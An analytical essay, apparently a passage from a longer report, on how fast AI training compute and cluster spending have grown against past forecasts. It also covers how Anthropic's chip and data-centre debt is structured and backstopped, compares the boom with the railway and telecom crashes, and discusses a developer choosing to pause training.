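Training computation had probably already fallen behind the trend. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend predicted for its release date. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of what the trend predicted for the end of 2021. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three years later than the trend predicted. Lohn and Musser were also right to expect better algorithms to matter more, since Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

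They thought that spending as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson was unlikely in the near term. No training run has cost that much so far, but a single cluster now costs nearly twice as much as that search, even after adjusting for inflation. The earlier trend in computation, a doubling every 3.4 months, meant more than 11-fold growth a year. Since that trend broke, the record has still grown about 5-fold a year.

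A larger dataset of more than a hundred notable models gave a doubling time of six months, which suggested that the original trend was too steep. Epoch AI used this doubling time to repeat Carey's calculation in 2022 and found that the trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly price-performance improved and how much specialised hardware helped. It gave the 8-year case 75% of the weight.

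Its projection for the largest training run in 2025 was too low. The median was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the upper bound was 1.4 × 10²⁶, but Grok 4 used more than three times the upper bound. Epoch AI had called these figures projections rather than predictions, and had assumed that growth would gradually slow towards the older trend of doubling about every 20 months.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

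In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). If he meant the cost of a training run, the forecast was far too high, because the largest known run by the end of 2025 cost about half a billion dollars.

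The forecast looks much more accurate if it is read as the cost of buying the hardware. In mid-2024, the leading sites had about 100,000 H100s, which would have cost roughly $4 billion including servers and networking. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's computing capacity, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents. These would cost about $12 billion at Colossus 2's price per H100-equivalent.

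Cottier and colleagues were more cautious, expecting the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. No run is known to have passed that mark, though Anthropic's postponed run may. Epoch AI also published a projection in which one run cost $140 billion by 2030. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, called this a "naive extrapolation" in Meyer's article. The cost of the largest run would have to grow 3.1-fold a year from Grok 4's to reach $140 billion by mid-2030. If it only doubled each year, it would reach about $16 billion.

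Lennart Heim, who researched the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. His date is about nine years later than Lohn and Musser's, mainly because he used a slower growth rate. Like them, Heim doubted that anyone would spend that much, and said a run costing even 1% of GDP would need to produce a very capable model.

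Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most accurate forecast of clusters. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* projected that the largest cluster in about 2026 would have a million H100-equivalents, draw one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, draws slightly less than a gigawatt and costs about $36 billion. He also expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, which looks likely based on TrendForce's figures.

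Aschenbrenner's next forecast was for ten million H100-equivalents in about 2028, at a cost of hundreds of billions. If capacity at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach that level in the first half of 2028. However, Meta's Hyperion should have only 3.7 million by January 2028, about half of what that trend implies. Berg and Ho calculated that a data centre of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. Their calculation describes what the hardware could do, and known training runs are far smaller.

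Spending on clusters grew faster than most forecasters expected, while the cost of individual training runs mostly grew more slowly than expected. Developers used much of the extra capacity to serve customers and run experiments. Carey assumed that large sums would go into a single run, as did Lohn and Musser. A forecaster who had instead estimated how much computing a successful AI business could use might have predicted cluster spending more accurately, though no such business existed in 2018.

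### The limit on taking a larger share

Leading developers have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its capacity grew about 4-fold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

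These estimates are tentative, especially for the other developers. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The three companies together had fewer than 4 million, or roughly 20% to 30% of the chips in operation. With the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half.

A group's share changes according to

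later share = current share × (its growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

where *t* is the number of years. In Epoch AI's illustration, where two companies quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year and takes just under five years to rise from 20% to 80%.

The limit could arrive sooner. The computing power of new chips sold is now growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If growth in the world total slowed to that rate while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, their share would rise from 20% at the end of 2025 to 80% at the end of 2028. Four or five large developers growing at the same pace as the two companies would reach the limit earlier, because they start with a larger share.

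They would also have to outbid the current users of those chips, such as advertising systems and smaller AI companies. Such bidding probably accounts for some of the 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026. Higher rents encourage manufacturers to make more chips, but developers get less computation for their money.

Once developers use most of the world's chips, their computing capacity can grow only about as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry's purchases of computing power would have to quadruple too. With computing power per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, annual spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, about $7 trillion in 2029 and about $19 trillion in 2030, or more than 60% of today's US GDP. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic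 growth dramatically.

Carey made a similar exception in 2018, saying that a tenfold yearly rise in computation could continue for longer than a decade if AI made the economy grow tenfold or more each year. Economic growth has not come close to that rate.

Individual runs could keep growing for a while despite this limit, because a developer could give its final run a larger share of its computing power and leave less for experiments. Once that share stopped rising, a run's computation would grow about as fast as the developer's total. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would grow about 1.7-fold a year and take about three years to go from $5 billion to $25 billion. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year, the same increase would take 1.3 years.

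### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much time horizon growth would slow if computing power grew more slowly.

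In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also need compute, so a slowdown in compute growth both limits the size of training runs and delays the discovery of better methods. The time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates over the period. From this, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of research compute would halve that of the time horizon.

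Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training computation. A single slope relating computation to time horizon fitted both families well, explaining about 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. With the algorithms fixed, ten times the computation lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The gains seemed to shrink at the largest amounts of computation, but this pattern weakened when they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training computation. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

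The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending until 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and on the assumption that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–30 rate. In this scenario, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Suppose growth continues at its current rate for three years and then slows to half that rate. A milestone originally four years away arrives after five years, because its last year of progress takes two. One originally eight years away arrives after 13.

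The model leaves out the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving algorithms without much more computing power. This is a serious limitation, because AI already does a growing share of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which a growing number of human researchers also contribute. In that version, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that the staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster.

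Anthropic's disclosure leaves the question open because, although the company's final training runs were small, its total compute bill was growing about 4-fold a year. If the experiments behind its better algorithms depended on that growth, a slowdown would still delay progress, even for a developer with small final runs.

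## Whether private commercial financing moves the limit

Governments paid for the Super Collider, the Webb telescope and Apollo, whereas AI relies mainly on customers, shareholders and lenders. With private money, AI has already grown past the scale at which several public projects stopped. It is less clear how much further it can grow, or what would stop it.

### Three views

A public project's budget rarely depends on its results. For example, CERN's income did not double after it discovered the Higgs boson, and private donors have pledged only about 5% of the cost of its next collider. An AI developer whose models sell well can spend more the next year without asking a legislature. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026. According to Rijo, its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (a net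 revenue retention of about 900%). If revenue sets the limit, growth in spending slows only when customers no longer want to buy much more.

Even so, Anthropic's revenue growth can't slow much further without falling behind the growth of its compute bill. That bill has been growing about 4-fold a year, or 41% a quarter. Nolan reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If revenue growth falls below 41% a quarter and the compute bill keeps growing at its current pace, compute will take up a rising share of revenue.

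A legislature can keep paying for a project that earns nothing, as Congress did when it raised the cap on the Webb telescope's development cost. Private lenders have no reason to continue once they stop expecting repayment, and many may stop at the same time. American utilities cut their reactor orders from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975. Some AI contracts could make a downturn worse. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could then lose sales and investment in the same year. On this view, private finance may allow a higher peak in spending, but growth stops sooner or more sharply.

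AI companies may be short of compute rather than money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to process tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing 3- to 4-fold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly reports that even record capital expenditure was not buying enough compute to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, new clusters have customers waiting, which gives lenders a good reason to finance them. Growth would slow if chips or power ran short, or if larger models stopped being worth their extra cost.

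Some people in the industry disagree. A sponsored article in The Information, based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, argues that capital is scarcer than compute. All three companies have an interest in the question, because they rent out AI chips and have to raise money to buy them. But one panellist, Lambda's Charles Fisher, thought timing could be more of a problem than capital, because demand appears much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

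### How Anthropic's suppliers helped it borrow

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the case is a good test of whether they will finance growth that has not happened yet.

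The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the deal, and Blackstone and several global banks joined them. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a company created for this transaction, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral.

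The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and about $24 billion of it should be paid out by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment available to secure it. The debt has three tranches, or layers, which differ in interest and in who gets paid first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
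| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPU systems go into service, backstops the debt by promising to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then pays what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders are not covered and are repaid last.

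Tranche B pays 2.75 percentage points more interest than tranche A2. Part of the difference compensates B lenders for being repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the full difference as an upper bound on the backstop's value. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, the backstop is therefore worth at most $660 million a year.

Tranche B is the best evidence that investors will lend to a developer based on its own prospects. But it is only 13% of the total, and the deal doesn't show that Anthropic could have borrowed the other $30 billion without Broadcom.

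Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion at 7.75% and committed to finishing the buildings. Google's support there takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, which may be one reason this debt costs more than most of the chip debt, although buildings last much longer than chips. In return for its promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

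### What the debt costs each year

If a borrower repays a debt in *n* equal yearly instalments at an interest rate *r*, each instalment is

yearly payment = debt × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

For the chips, treating the whole debt as if it carried the A2 rate, this gives

$34.5 billion × 0.0575 ÷ (1 − 1.0575⁻⁵) ≈ $8.1 billion

That was about 90% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. By May 2026, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion and the same payment was about 17% of it, falling to 12% at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion. Anthropic never had to spend 90% of its revenue on these chips, because the racks had not yet arrived. Revenue grew before the full payments fell due, as the lenders had bet it would.

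The data-centre debt adds about $2.2 billion a year if the project companies repay all of it over ten years at Lake Mariner's interest rate. Actual rents will be higher, since the owners want a profit.

Interest rates have little effect on the chip payments. At 8.5% on the whole $34.5 billion, the yearly payment would be $8.8 billion, 8% more, because most of each payment repays principal. The cost of a reactor that takes twelve years to build is much more sensitive to interest rates. Higher rates alone are therefore unlikely to stop developers from leasing chips, but they would have to stop if lenders refused to lend.

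Later deals will be a harder test. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe this deal as the first in a series meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, chips for 20 gigawatts could cost almost $700 billion. If Anthropic paid its own commitments of $895.4 billion evenly over two decades, it would pay about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic can easily afford the first deal, but it needs more growth to afford the rest comfortably.

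Anthropic has also raised money by selling shares. In November 2026, it priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering was the largest ever, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic (2026) reports receiving about $91.6 billion from the offering before fees, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies.

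Together, these sums would cover about three years of Anthropic's compute spending at the third quarter's rate, or about 14 months if that spending kept quadrupling each year. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the growth out of revenue.

### Whether backstops spread the risk

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying two years into the chip lease. For simplicity, this example assumes that all the racks arrived at the start and that Anthropic had repaid every tranche in proportion. Anthropic would still owe $21.8 billion, including $19.0 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders. If chips lose 28% of their value each year, the racks would sell for about $17.9 billion. Broadcom would owe about $1 billion, and the B lenders would lose their remaining $2.8 billion.

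That assumes a normal market for used chips. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the racks might sell for half as much, and Broadcom would owe about $10 billion, probably while its own chip sales were falling.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent for chips, as Rijo found in the filing's exhibits. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it each quarter. Broadcom could have as much as $71 billion at risk if the notes and the backstop cover different chips, and less if they overlap.

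Google is even more closely involved. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic under commitments worth about $121.3 billion, invests in the company and guarantees Fluidstack's rent. Broadcom and Google bought shares in the November private sale, along with AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose a customer and an investment and still have to pay for data centres that Anthropic no longer used.

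Backstops spread the risk of one developer failing while the rest of the industry does well, because suppliers like Google and Broadcom have other income and could find other users for the chips. But they concentrate the risk of a general fall in demand, because the suppliers covering the losses would be losing sales too. Lenders with a backstop may also check less carefully whether the developer can pay.

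### Signs of strain in 2026

The large cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023, while operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Choosing a different starting date for the trend shifts that estimate by about a quarter either way.

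Oracle had already crossed, while Microsoft would not cross until about the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in a year, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

After the crossing, the companies need outside money or savings for a growing share of their capital expenditure:

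share needed = 1 − (1.23 ÷ 1.70)ᵗ

where *t* is the number of years since the crossing. After one year the share is 28%, and after two it is 48%. At an annual spending rate of $1 trillion, 28% would be $280 billion. These sums don't mean that the companies are losing money. All five were still profitable, because the cost of a data centre counts against profit gradually over its life.

The large cloud companies have already begun to raise money from investors. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects AI-related bonds from these companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Two more doublings would bring them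 to about a third of the current total, which would be hard to reach because lenders usually limit how much they lend to one industry.

Broader counts of AI debt for 2026 are roughly twice as large. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives one estimate of $599 billion and a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank puts the cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), and the companies will use much of what they have promised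 to pay for.

Share prices fell too. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors were still willing to invest in AI but had become choosier.

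OpenAI looks more vulnerable. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is too short to establish a trend. But its revenue only about equals its expected compute bill for 2026. If growth doesn't resume, OpenAI will depend heavily on investors, and Axios had already reported weaker demand for its shares in April.

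Companies that rent out chips may be in a worse position. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielding around 18%. That yield is more than twice the rate on tranche B, though the comparison is loose because CoreWeave's bonds are unsecured.

Professional forecasters mostly expect growth in spending to slow. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company S&P Global Ratings expects six large cloud companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes that growth in capital expenditure will ease from 2028 while revenue accelerates. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts' consensus is that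 spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

That would be a clear change in the trend, but analysts have forecast even the current year poorly. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web.

### Railways in the 1840s and telecoms around 2000

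Private investors have paid for enormous build-outs before, and two of the best known ended in a crash.

In Britain, railway share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by roughly two thirds by 1850. Construction spending kept growing until 1847, when it reached about 7% of national income, around fifteen times Apollo's peak-year share. By the early 1850s, it had dropped by more than two thirds. Spending peaked two years after share prices because buyers paid only a small deposit at first and the railway company could later demand the rest, so investors who regretted their purchase still had to pay for the line.

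American telecom companies spent about $120 billion on equipment and networks in 2000, a little over 1% of GDP, and less than half as much by 2003. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new fibre lay unused because internet traffic had grown quickly but not nearly as quickly as companies had claimed, and because engineers had learned to send much more data through each fibre.

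During the crashes, British railways carried more passengers each year, and internet traffic roughly doubled annually. Growing revenue did not protect investors who had paid too much for capacity, which is a serious problem for the revenue view. AI companies could also turn out to have overpaid for capacity if better algorithms or cheaper chips let them serve customers with much less hardware than they have ordered.

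The crashes only partly support the withdrawal view. Private spending fell steeply, but Apollo's spending also fell by two thirds between 1967 and 1971, and Congress stopped the Super Collider in a single year. Private investors did not clearly withdraw faster than legislatures, though they paid for much more before withdrawing, at least for the railways.

Supplier financing was part of the telecom crash. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. When customers such as Winstar failed, Lucent lost sales and the money it had lent. Broadcom and Google are in a stronger position than Lucent was, but their promises to lenders carry the same kind of risk.

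The main difference from telecoms is that AI capacity is scarce. In 2001 most of the fibre was unused, whereas in 2026 AI developers were paying extra for any chips they could get. But a shortage can disappear quickly if many companies order new capacity at once and it arrives after demand has slowed.

Britain still uses many of the railway lines from the 1840s, and later internet companies bought unused fibre cheaply. Much less would survive an AI crash. Nearly two thirds of the cost of a large site goes on servers and network equipment, which lose most of their value within five years. The buildings, power connections and algorithms would last.

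### Limits that developers choose

None of the three views accounts for a developer that has money, chips and customers but decides to wait. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

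The delay has little effect on spending. Six weeks of compute at the third quarter's rate costs about $4.6 billion, and Anthropic has to pay for most of it whether or not a large run is under way. The chips can meanwhile serve customers or run smaller experiments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A much longer pause could slow the growth of training runs while leaving capital expenditure almost unchanged.

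Financing makes longer pauses harder. The lease on the chips costs about $8 billion a year even if Anthropic has no new model to sell, and the company could lose some of Google's funding if it misses revenue targets. Shareholders have less power to object because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its public purpose against their interests, and because a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. A developer without such an arrangement, or with less cash, would find it harder to pause for long.

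### Observations that would tell the views apart

If AI spending slows, total capital expenditure alone won't reveal the cause, and it may react late. British railway companies kept spending for two years after share prices had peaked, and AI companies have also signed contracts that run for years. New commitments are a better early sign than spending. The causes should also affect revenue, borrowing costs and chip rents in a different order:

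| Cause of the slowdown | AI revenue | Borrowing costs for AI companies | Rents for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stop buying more | slows first | rise afterwards | fall |
| Investors withdraw | still growing at first | rise first | hold up until developers run short of cash |
| Chips or power run short | growing, but capacity holds it back | stay moderate | rise |
| Larger models stop being worth the cost | still growing | stay moderate | fall as developers train less |

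In 2026, the evidence mostly pointed to chip scarcity. Chip rents rose, and Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity. Borrowing costs were less consistent. Anthropic's chip debt carried rates of 5.75% to 8.5%, while CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 18%. The withdrawal view would gain support if stronger companies also had to pay much more to borrow while chips stayed scarce and revenue kept growing.

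The revenue view predicts that OpenAI will scale back its plans if its sales stay flat, while Anthropic continues to expand. If investors are instead withdrawing from AI in general, both companies should have trouble raising money, whatever their sales.

The next deals in the 20-gigawatt series will test this more directly. In the first deal, lenders put up 13% of the money without Broadcom's protection. A larger unprotected share at similar interest rates would mean lenders had come to trust the developers' own revenue. If lenders insisted on protection for all the money they lent, further growth would depend on how much risk Broadcom and Google were willing to take.
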